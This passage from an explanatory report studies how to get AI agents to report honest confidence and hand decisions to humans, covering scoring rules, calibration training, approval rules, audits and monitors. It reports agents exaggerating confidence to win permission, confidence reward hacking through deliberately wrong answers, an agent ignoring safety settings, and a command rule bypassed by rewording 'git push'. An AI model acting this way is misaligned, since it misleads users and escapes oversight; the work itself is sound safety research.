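If k is 100 times B, the right side is 0.10, and the agent reports any value from 0.65 to 0.75 as 0.75. The last column of the table uses the earlier example, in which the loss is 1 for asking and 4 for a mistake, and the agent's true chances are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.

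| Penalty weight k | True confidence that the agent reports as 0.75 | User's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16B | 0.50 to 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 100B | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 400B | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 10,000B | 0.74 to 0.75 | 0.7504 |
| Honest agent | none | 0.75 |

Halving the band of confidences in which the agent gains by lying takes four times the penalty, and no penalty eliminates the band. The benefit of crossing the threshold stays the same however small the lie is, while the expected penalty for lying shrinks with the square of the lie. At k = 100B, an agent with a confidence of 74.9% can gain B by reporting 75%, which raises its expected penalty by one ten-thousandth of B.

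This affects the user as if the agent were overconfident by the width of the band. At k = 100B, she could notice a cluster of reports at exactly 0.75, of which only about 70% come true.

### Deducting the agent's stake

In Boutilier's example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the town park if rain is unlikely and rent a banquet hall otherwise. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor rents it, so under an ordinary scoring rule the forecaster still has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

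Boutilier's remedy is to pay the expert a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision taken. In the example with the gate, the user would deduct B each time she let the agent act. The agent would then gain nothing on balance from getting permission, so honest reporting would again be its best policy. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honest reporting optimal has this form.

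To apply this method, the principal (the mayor or the user) must know how much the expert gains from each decision under each outcome. She can keep how she decides private, announce the score, and promise to make the deduction afterwards, as long as the expert can check which decision she took.

Experts may also refuse to take part if the deduction is large. Ensuring that they take part whatever they believe can require payments as large as the difference in value between their best and worst decisions. Boutilier therefore advises using experts who want what the principal wants, have little at stake, or cannot refuse to give a forecast. Most AI agents presumably belong in the last group.

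If the principal knows each stake only to within some range δ, she can't guarantee honesty. But Boutilier proves that the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if the principal always picks the same point in the range, such as the middle. Misreports also matter only near the threshold, where the principal is almost indifferent between the two decisions.

In the example, if the user underestimates B by a quarter, the agent still gains 0.25B from acting. At k = 100B, it then overstates its confidence when its true confidence is up to 5 points below the threshold, instead of up to 10. If she overestimates B by a quarter, the agent loses 0.25B by acting. An agent with a true confidence between 75% and 80% would then report slightly less than 75% to avoid the charge.

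### Raising the bar

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) point out in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that a user can't impose deductions on an agent that has no budget and whose reward was fixed in training. They consider an overseer who inherits the scoring rule, perhaps from that training, and controls only the approval rule, which sets the probability of approving each report.

They prove that the best approval rule for the overseer never keeps all reports honest. That rule approves every agent above the threshold and none below it, and any rule that does this gives some agents a reason to misreport. Misreporting would be easy to correct under a rule whose approval probability rises in a straight line with the report, for example one that approves a report of 40% four times in ten. At k = 100B, every agent would add half a percentage point to its report, and the overseer could subtract it. But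 this rule often approves agents that should ask and refuses agents that should act. In this setting, only a rule that ignores the report keeps every agent honest.

The way out is to expect the exaggeration and set the bar higher. With the quadratic rule, the new bar is the true threshold plus √(B/k), which is 0.85 in the example. Three kinds of agent then behave as follows:

- **True confidence below 0.75:** claiming 0.85 costs more than B, so the agent reports honestly and the user refuses it.
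- **True confidence from 0.75 to 0.85:** claiming 0.85 costs B or less, so the agent exaggerates and the user approves it.
- **True confidence above 0.85:** the agent reports honestly and the user approves it.

The user approves exactly the agents she would have approved if she could see their true confidence, and her average loss falls from 0.79 back to 0.75. The right bar is the same whether hard tasks are common or rare. The result is also the same if, instead of using a sudden cut-off, she approves nothing up to 80%, everything from 85%, and a steadily rising share in between.

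The method has several conditions, and some are hard to meet.

**The prize B can't be too large relative to the penalty.** A report can't exceed 100%, so the penalty weight must be at least 16B for a threshold of 0.75. It must be at least 2,500B for a threshold of 0.98, which is appropriate when a mistake is fifty times as bad as a question. With that threshold and a weight of only 100B, every agent with a true confidence of 90% or more would claim 100%. If the user approved them all, her average loss would be 1.30, which is worse than if the agent asked every time. Lovén and Tarkoma's fallback is to approve only some of the agents that claim 100%, so that the claim is worth less. Here the user would approve 4% of them, which is barely different from approving none.

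The logarithmic rule avoids this limit because the expected penalty for a false claim of certainty is infinite. At k = 100B and a threshold of 0.98, the bar would be about 99.4%. This works only if the agent can report its confidence in tenths of a percentage point and the penalty is uncapped.

**The overseer must know B/k.** If B is four times as large as the user thinks, a bar of 0.85 lets through every agent above 0.65. If the agent gains nothing from acting, it reports honestly, and the same bar wrongly excludes agents between 0.75 and 0.85. Either error brings the average loss back to 0.79. The correct bar also depends on the scoring rule. In one of Lovén and Tarkoma's examples with a different rule, the correct bar is 0.62, while the formula for the quadratic rule would give 0.70.

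Nobody besides the gate can rely on the reported confidence. Lovén and Tarkoma distinguish a gate, which uses the report once and discards it, from a reader such as a clinician looking at a triage score. The clinician would see 85% for patients whose true figure was anywhere from 75% to 85%.

**The agent must know its own chance of success.** An agent that is ten points overconfident will estimate its chance at 0.75 when it is really 0.65, and the prize will lead it to claim 0.85. The raised bar corrects for the exaggeration but not for the mistaken estimate.

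### When nobody sees the outcome

So far, the user has always learned whether the agent was right. Boutilier's mayor also learns whether the forecast was right, because it rains or stays dry wherever the ceremony takes place. Boutilier contrasts this with the earlier model of Othman and Sandholm, which Chen and Kash extended, where the principal sees an outcome only for the decision she takes. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper scoring rule doesn't produce honest reports in that model.

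If the user can apply the quadratic penalty only when the agent acts, the agent can avoid it by reporting less than 0.75. If it acts, it gains B but expects a penalty of at least kp(1 − p). At k = 100B, a penalty meant to discourage bluffing therefore makes the agent hand over control unless it is about 99% sure.

If the user needs only the agent's decision to answer or abstain, and not its confidence as a number, a simple scoring rule is enough. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence threshold. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3, so answering has a positive expected score only when the agent is more than 75% confident. The user doesn't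 need to find out whether the agent would have been right in the cases where it abstains.

This rule also works well when the agent has a stake in acting. If the user multiplies the payments by 100B, an agent that gains B from acting will act when its confidence is above 74.75%, so the band is a quarter of a percentage point wide instead of ten points. But the user learns only whether the agent's confidence is above or below 0.75, and she would have to set new payments for a task with a different threshold.

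To get honest numbers for every case, the user has to see some outcomes that she would normally miss. Lovén and Tarkoma report that Chen and colleagues showed this requires a decision rule that gives every option some chance of being chosen. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), always choosing the option with the best forecast can fail to make honesty the best strategy under any scoring rule, but a randomised decision rule can succeed. The user would occasionally let an unsure agent act, and scale up its score in those cases to make up for their rarity.

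But some of those actions will be harmful. If a mistake is fifty times as bad as a question and the agent has a 60% chance of being right, letting it act 2% of the time instead of always asking raises the average loss on that case from 1 to 1.38.

### Recording the answer first

The agent could instead write down its answer before it escalates, so that someone can score it later. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's models did this by making a prediction before choosing whether to implement it. The approach suits questions whose correct answer is the same whoever decides, such as whether a comment is toxic. It can also work for code, because the user can test a proposed fix without releasing it. It works less well when the result can be seen only after someone acts, such as by sending an email to an angry customer.

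The score also depends on the accuracy of the human's answer. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and the agent is 95% sure of its own answer. The agent expects the person to agree only 86% of the time, so a score based on agreement rewards it for reporting 86% instead of 95%. If the person sees the agent's answer first, they may adopt it, which rewards the agent for being persuasive.

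Recording the answer doesn't change the agent's stake in acting, and it gives the agent a new way to cheat. When k is 100, an agent that believes it has a 70% chance of being right expects a penalty of 21 for reporting that honestly. If it instead records an answer it knows is wrong and reports 0% confidence, the penalty is zero. That confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the answer is useless to the person who now has to decide.

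### Training language models on scoring rules

Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they found it when they trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely. When the reward was the quadratic or logarithmic score alone, the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model fell to 0.03% or less on every set of questions.

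The remedy is to reward right answers as well. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and the quadratic penalty is subtracted with k = 1. An honest model's expected score is then p², where p is its chance of being right, so it always gains by trying harder. With k = 2, its expected score is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. On any question it will probably get wrong, it does better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0.

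The experiments partly supported this. On reading questions with some of the source text removed, rewarding only right answers gave accuracies of 63% on easy questions and 21% on hard ones. With k = 2 these fell to 53% and 10%, a proportionally much larger loss on the hard questions. With k = 1 they were 63% and 20%. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from researchers at MIT, had already proposed the version with k = 1 and proved that it encourages accuracy and calibration. In its experiments, ordinary training, which scores answers only as right or wrong, made calibration worse, while this reward improved calibration and kept accuracy high.

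Another way to prevent deliberate wrong answers is to score the confidence separately. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer a question, fixed that answer, and rewarded only its stated confidence, using the logarithmic rule. They trained it on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and also tested it on medical and common-sense questions that it had not trained on.

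| Questions | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used in training) | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Medical | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Common sense | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The model's accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%. The rise in AUROC is the more valuable result, because changing the threshold could not have produced it. The gains were much smaller on unfamiliar questions, and an agent in everyday use will get many of those. The model gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which is too coarse for a threshold of 98%. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

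Designers can also choose which way a model errs. Tan and colleagues compared several proper scoring rules that penalise overstated and understated confidence by different amounts. Models trained with rules that were harsher on overstatement were generally less overconfident. Such rules seem useful for an agent whose mistakes would be serious, although one of them cut accuracy on easy problems in a mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

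### Does a training reward act like a payment?

In the theory, the agent knows the scoring rule and chooses the report that will score highest. A training reward instead changes the model after each attempt. Once training stops, the model receives no more rewards but keeps whatever habits scored well.

A model therefore learns to exploit a bad rule only if it happens to find the exploit during training. With k = 2, Qwen's accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems. On another set, it got 32% of the hard problems right, the same as when only right answers counted, although it had an incentive to give up on many of them. The theory is better at predicting which rewards are risky than what a particular model will do.

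Training can have an advantage over payment, because a payment gives the agent a reason to report its existing estimate honestly, whereas training can also improve the estimate. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that their model already held information about its own errors and learned to use it. Their method doesn't require the model to have had an accurate belief that it wasn't reporting.

The agent's stake in getting permission depends on what its training rewards. Lovén and Tarkoma interpret B/k as the weight that training puts on getting permission relative to accuracy. In *Rewarding Doubt*, the stated confidence affected only the score, so B was zero and exaggeration earned nothing. A developer could train a model this way and add the gate only afterwards. But if the developer later trains the model on completed tasks or user ratings, permission to act becomes valuable, and the model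 again has an incentive to exaggerate.

A prompt can also give an agent a stake in its confidence report without any training, as it did for gpt-oss-120b in the Confidence Game. Bani-Harouni et al. and Tan et al. scored confidence on questions where nothing else was at stake, so their results don't show whether the reports would stay improved under a prompt that promises the agent more work if it sounds sure.

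## Limits, audits and outside estimates that do not rest on the agent's word

Scoring rules are designed to make honest reporting the agent's best policy. Other safeguards can work even if the agent is mistaken or dishonest about its confidence, though most require more human attention.

### Rules the user sets in advance

Users of the Electric Elves could limit their Friday agents in advance. Scerri and colleagues doubted that users could express what they knew about their own habits as rewards and probabilities, and Friday might have needed an arbitrarily large number of interactions to learn it. So the researchers built a tool that let users pick features of a situation, such as the time or the user's location, and specify what Friday must or must not do in that situation.

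A user could forbid or require a state, or an action within a state. Friday must have a probability of exactly 0 of ever reaching a forbidden state, or of reaching a state and then taking an action forbidden there. For required states and actions, the probability must be exactly 1.

Some users forbade Friday, their agent, from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others made Friday ask them whenever they were in their office at the time of a meeting, because they knew they would always answer. Another constraint stopped Friday from acting alone five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the other attendees whether its user was coming.

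A user's constraints also rule out earlier actions that might lead to a forbidden state. If a user forbids meetings at noon, Friday may not postpone an 11:45 meeting by 15 minutes, although the user never mentioned delays. If the constraints rule out every action in some state, that state becomes forbidden too.

When Friday worked out its policy, it put prohibitions first, requirements second and expected utility last, so neither high confidence nor a large expected gain could lead it to break a prohibition. If the constraints conflicted, it could detect this and notify the user.

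Scerri and colleagues proved that the resulting policy never breaks a prohibition if the algorithm marks the starting state as safe. Errors in the size of Friday's probabilities don't affect this guarantee, because the algorithm rules out an action if it has any chance of leading to a forbidden state, whether that chance is 90% or 0.1%. But the guarantee fails if the model treats a change as impossible and it happens anyway.

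Friday also had to recognise its current state. It could check the time reliably, but it relied partly on the Palm's GPS receiver to locate its user. If the user left the Palm on a desk, Friday could apply the office rule to someone who had gone home.

The user also has to foresee the cases a limit should cover. Nobody had forbidden Friday from delaying a meeting 50 times, presumably because nobody had imagined it, and the designers ruled it out only after it happened. A broad prohibition can bring back an old problem, because if Friday may never act alone on a meeting, the other attendees have to sit in the meeting room while Friday waits for its user.

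The users' constraints merged into a set of ten. These removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the tested version of the model and cut the average number of actions available in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5. No single user was able or willing to supply ten, so Friday still made most decisions from its own estimates. A constraint requires a user's attention when they write it and each time it makes the agent ask.

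### Approval rules for coding agents

Coding agents now have similar rules. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a user or company can deny a type of action, require approval for it, or allow it without a prompt. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't override a broad deny rule.

Permission rules don't depend on the agent's confidence. According to Anthropic's documentation, they are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Instructions in a prompt or project file influence what the model tries to do, but they don't change what Claude Code lets it do. The difference matters for an agent like the one at PocketOS, which went ahead despite explicit safety rules in its project's settings.

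In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic warns that this "does not guarantee safety". Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, which makes the ask rules more important. Those rules still prompt the user in auto mode and, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, in the mode that skips most other checks.

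A rule for a command applies only to the form its author wrote down. For example, a rule that blocks `git push`, which sends code to a shared server, doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. An agent could get past the rule without trying to, by writing the command in a less common way. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary, and recommends sandboxing for firm limits. A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach, however the agent writes it.

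Friday's constraints let a user forbid a result, such as a meeting at noon, and the algorithm found the actions that might lead to it. This was an advantage over command rules, which require the person writing them to think of every such action. Mirsky and colleagues want users to be able to limit an agent's resources, tools and task scope without specifying every action, and a sandbox comes closer to this than a list of commands.

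Each time an approval rule applies, it takes some of the user's attention. An agent that runs 500 commands a day would interrupt its user 500 times if every command needed approval, but five times if the ask rules covered one command in a hundred. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic later reported that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

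*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and having people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact. It also recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

### Correcting reports from a track record

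A user with a record of an agent's past reports and results can correct, or recalibrate, its confidence herself. If the agent reported 80% confidence on each of 200 finished tasks and 130 of them succeeded, she can treat its next report of 80% as 65%.

She will rarely have 200 results at every confidence level, so in practice she fits a curve through all of them. Platt scaling, a common method, uses

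corrected confidence = σ(a · logit(reported confidence) + b)

Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. Changing b shifts all the reports up or down, and changing a stretches or compresses them. With a fixed at 1, a shift that turns 80% into 65% also turns 95% into 90%. Isotonic regression, the main alternative, fits a step function that never decreases as the reported confidence rises.

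Recalibration can remove most of a very large calibration error. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and fitted each correction on 200 questions with known answers. On grade-school science questions, Platt scaling cut the calibration error of Gemma 3 1B from 0.687 to 0.030. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) similarly found, for mathematical questions, that a large initial error can be corrected well if labelled answers are available.

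But the corrected figures didn't help decide when Gemma 3 1B should ask. It was right on only 25.5% of the questions, and its AUROC was 0.516, barely better than chance. Gemma 3 12B was right 89.2% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.509. After correction, its user would know that it was usually right, but would have almost no idea which answers to check.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used Platt scaling to estimate how much a correction could achieve for seven models, but describes the method as unusable in practice because fitting it requires known outcomes from the same domain.

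A correction can stop working when the tasks change. Shen set each model's threshold on the science questions so that at most 20% of the answers it gave alone would be wrong. Shen then used the same thresholds on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. All five models tested exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Rescaling the confidence separately for each task reduced Gemma 3 12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed about 30 points over.

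The agent may also change its reports in response to the correction. Suppose the user treats a reported 80% as 65% and no longer lets the agent act at that level. If the agent gains from acting, it can report 95% for the same tasks. Her old correction curve turns this into 90%, so she lets it act. If a mistake is four times as bad as a question, each of these tasks now has an average loss of 1.4, compared with 1.0 for asking. She will discover this only after enough of the tasks reported at 95% have failed. This can happen without any planning by the agent if its training continues and rewards the reports that win approval.

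Correction cannot help when an agent that misreports its confidence gives easy and hard tasks the same number. Isotonic regression can reveal this problem because its fitted step function becomes flat. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, and to one in the worst cases.

Building the record can take a lot of work. If checking an answer takes five minutes, checking 200 takes about 17 hours. Shen found that a correction fitted separately for each model and task had less than half the calibration error of one shared by all models, so a new model version may need a new record. According to Shaikh, the limit on an agent's extra loss shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled runs, so halving the limit takes four times as many runs. The record takes people much less work where results arrive automatically, for example from tests of code.

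### Random audits

A record of discovered failures will be incomplete, because people notice deleted databases more readily than small errors in a report. In a random audit, a person checks a random sample of the decisions the agent did not escalate.

Suppose an auditor checks 50 decisions that an agent reported with 80% confidence. If the agent is calibrated, about 40 should be right, give or take 3. If its true success rate on such decisions is only 65%, 32 or 33 should be right. An auditor who flags the agent when 35 or fewer are right would catch the overconfident agent about 81% of the time and wrongly flag a calibrated one about 6% of the time. At a 5% audit rate, collecting 50 such cases takes 1,000 decisions reported with 80% confidence.

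Detecting smaller biases and rarer mistakes takes many more audits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether researchers still understand work that AI has done for them. It calculates that if a quarter of cases are failures, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. The last row of this table uses the same formula.

| What the audits should reveal | Audits needed | Decisions at a 5% audit rate |
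|---|---|---|
| Reports of 80% that come true 65% of the time | 50 | 1,000 |
| Reports of 80% that come true 75% of the time, detected about as reliably | 450 | 9,000 |
| At least one failure, if 25% of decisions are failures | 17 | 340 |
| At least one failure, if 2% of decisions are failures | 228 | 4,560 |

The number of audits matters much more than the share of decisions they cover. You can learn about as much from fifty random audits of an agent that makes a million decisions as from fifty of an agent that makes a thousand. At ten minutes each, fifty audits take a little over eight hours.

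Auditors learn less if the agent doesn't record its confidence. In the earlier example, an agent's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and it should ask below 0.75. A well-calibrated agent is right in 87.5% of the decisions it keeps. One that is 15 points overconfident keeps everything above 0.60 and is right in 80% of them. In 50 audited decisions, that is about 44 right answers against 40, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. Both figures are also above 75%, so an auditor who checked only whether the average cleared the threshold would pass both agents. The overconfident agent does harm by keeping the cases between 0.60 and 0.75, and an auditor can pick these out only if the agent has recorded its estimates.

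An auditor can also apply a scoring rule to the sampled cases. If audits cover 5% of decisions, the penalty has to be 20 times as large to give the agent the same incentive as scoring every decision. Auditing doesn't require letting an unsure agent act just to see what happens.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses audits to adjust the threshold continuously. The system sends every decision below the threshold to a human and spot-checks a small random share of the rest. A mistake found by a spot check raises the threshold, and one found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If the system spot-checks 5% of the decisions above the threshold and aims to let at most 10% of mistakes through unseen, a mistake found by a spot check moves the threshold 170 times as far as one found below it, largely because each spot-checked mistake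 represents about 20 mistakes.

They prove that the share of mistakes that escape will differ from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where η sets how far the threshold moves each time, γ is the spot-check rate and n is the expected number of mistakes. If η and γ are both 0.05, the difference is at most one percentage point after 4,000 mistakes, but it could be ten points after 400. The guarantee is therefore weak for an agent that rarely errs. Another version of the method limits unseen mistakes as a share of all decisions, which works better in that case.

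The proof holds regardless of the quality of the confidence scores, even if they change in response to past audits. It therefore covers an agent that misreports its confidence, as long as the agent can't tell which decisions the system will spot-check. Dishonest reports still waste human time. If the scores carry no information, a 10% target can be met only by checking 90% of decisions at random. Gibbs and colleagues also recalibrate the scores as audit results come in, which reduced the number of audits in most of their experiments without weakening the guarantee.

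The proof assumes that the auditor is always right. If auditors overlooked half of all mistakes at random, 10% of mistakes would still go through unaudited, and auditors would miss another 45%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests putting known errors into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch, much as Anthropic did when it swapped dangerous commands into permission prompts. It also suggests having people make some decisions themselves, which maintains their skills and produces labelled examples.

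Leading AI companies audit far less than 5% of their agents' work. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from company reports that people at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts of internal agents' work a week, at most about 0.0001% of the total. At OpenAI, the monitoring system escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for review. To review 5%, Anthropic would have to read at least 2.5 million transcripts a week.

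Automatic monitors flagged those 50 transcripts for possible harmful behaviour, so they don't show how often unflagged work goes wrong. Fifty random transcripts a week would take a similar amount of reading and would be enough to estimate how often a common error occurs. They would almost certainly miss a rare one, so it makes sense to keep reviewing the flagged cases too.

### Estimates from outside the agent

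A designer can get the estimate from a source other than the agent instead of correcting the agent's confidence. In the main experiments of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the prompt included a hint with an accuracy figure for each group of similar cases, taken from a decision tree trained on past human decisions.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the escalation rule. In each one, the model read the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by how many times worse a mistake was than a question, and escalated if the result was above 1. The training used hotel bookings, loan applications and Wikipedia comments, with mistakes between 2 and 50 times as bad as questions.

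The trained model chose correctly on all four sets of decisions, including the film ratings it hadn't trained on, with one exception. Its only error came under an alternative wording, in a case where acting and asking were equally good.

Without the decision tree's figure, the model chose correctly about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic properly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, which was generally too high. When a mistake was four times as bad as a question, only 48% to 68% of its choices were correct. The threshold for acting there is 75%, so the invented accuracy nearly always led the model to act. When a mistake was 50 times as bad, the threshold was 98%, and the same invented figure correctly led it to ask. The 84% average therefore overstates how well the model judges close cases.

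The perfect score shows only that the model learned to apply a figure it was given, because the researchers counted a choice as correct if it followed from the group's accuracy. If the decision tree were wrong, the model would presumably make the wrong choice too. A tree like this also needs a long record of similar decisions. The hotel data contained 119,390 bookings, but few organisations have comparable records for an unusual change to their software. Where such records exist, the method takes almost no human attention until the tree needs updating.

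A second language model can judge cases for which no such records exist. Gibbs and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 eight times whether another model's response to a harmful request was a refusal, and used the share of "refusal" votes as the confidence that the response was safe. On 7,040 responses that people had rated, this confidence averaged 0.83 for safe responses and 0.05 for unsafe ones. On a second set, which included attempts to fool automated judges, the averages were 0.74 and 0.05. The second model in Claude Code's auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, far more than the human testers did.

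Agreement among a model's own answers is harder to trust. The small models in Saketos and colleagues' medical test were often wrong even when all their answers matched. Agreement measures consistency, and a model with a firm misconception will consistently repeat it. Separate models can also share misconceptions, especially if they come from the same developer. Collecting several votes takes computing time instead of human time, but someone still has to check the votes against known answers now and then.

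### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The usual procedure needs cases with known answers that were not used to train the model (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*).

Suppose there are 99 such cases and the user wants the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time.

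1. For each case, take the probability that the model gave to the right answer and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. The position comes from multiplying 0.9 by 99 + 1. Say this score is 0.85.
3. For a new case, include every answer whose score is at most 0.85, which means every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

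If Friday gave its user an 80% chance of arriving on time, 17% of being late and 3% of not coming, the set would contain "on time" and "late". A designer could have the agent ask whenever the set contains more than one answer. With probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%, the set would contain only "on time", and Friday would act without asking.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, as long as the new case and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. Poor probabilities lead to larger sets, so under this rule the user has to answer more questions.

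Exchangeability fails when the tasks or the agent's behaviour change after the labelled cases are collected. The 90% guarantee is also an average over all cases. If nine tenths of cases are easy and their sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, the sets for the remaining hard cases could contain it only 45% of the time. Hullman and colleagues warn that applied papers occasionally describe the guarantee, wrongly, as applying to each individual case.

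This is a serious problem for an agent that acts whenever its set contains a single answer. For example, an agent might handle 1,000 cases, half with one answer in the set and half with several. If all the larger sets contain the right answer and 400 of the single answers are right, the right answer is in the set in 900 cases, which meets a 90% guarantee. But the agent acted alone in 500 cases and was wrong in 100 of them, an error rate of 20%. Some methods give a separate guarantee for each group of cases, but they need more labelled data.

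Shen's method instead limits the error rate among the answers the model gives alone. It counts the model's mistakes above each threshold on 200 labelled questions and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If no threshold keeps this below the user's limit, the model has to hand over every question. With a 20% limit, the method let the model answer some questions alone in only three of 22 combinations of model and task. With a 10% limit, it did so in none. Qwen 2.5 14B was later wrong on only 8.1% of the science questions it answered alone, but 200 labelled questions were too few to establish in advance that its error rate was below 10%.
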